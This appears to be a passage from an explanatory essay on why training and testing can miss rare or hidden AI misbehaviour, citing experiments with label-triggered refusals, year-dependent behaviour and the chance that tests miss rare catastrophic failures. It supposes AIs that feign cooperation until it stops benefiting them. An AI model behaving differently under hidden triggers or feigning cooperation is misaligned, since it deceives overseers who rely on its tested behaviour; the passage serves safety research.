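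In the experiment with Alice and Bob, training on questions labelled A raised the model's accuracy on them from 40% to 63%. Its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because Alice refuses them, although the questions were the same apart from the label. The training results alone showed a steady improvement and gave no sign of this fall.

Selection has almost no effect over a few generations on differences that rarely show. Suppose two models are equally successful except in 1% of situations, where one does half as well as the other. The better model has an overall advantage of about 0.5% per release. Over five releases, the ratio of its share to the other model's rises by only 2.5%, and growing from a 1% share to 99% would take more than 1,800 releases. Yet people who ask about a model's values may want to know precisely how it behaves in rare situations such as emergencies.

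Tests have the same weakness. Müller and colleagues argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. If a model fails disastrously on 1 in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the failure.

Cooperative behaviour can have different causes too. Millidge describes human values as rules of thumb, such as not stealing, that save people from working out when cooperation benefits them. AIs with enough computing power might work this out every time. They could behave just like AIs that valued cooperation until circumstances changed and cooperating no longer benefited them.

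More rounds of training do not necessarily close the gap. Barzdukas and colleagues also built a model whose behaviour depends on the year attached to a task. Training on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those tasks, but it still did poorly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed the problem for that year but not for 2027.
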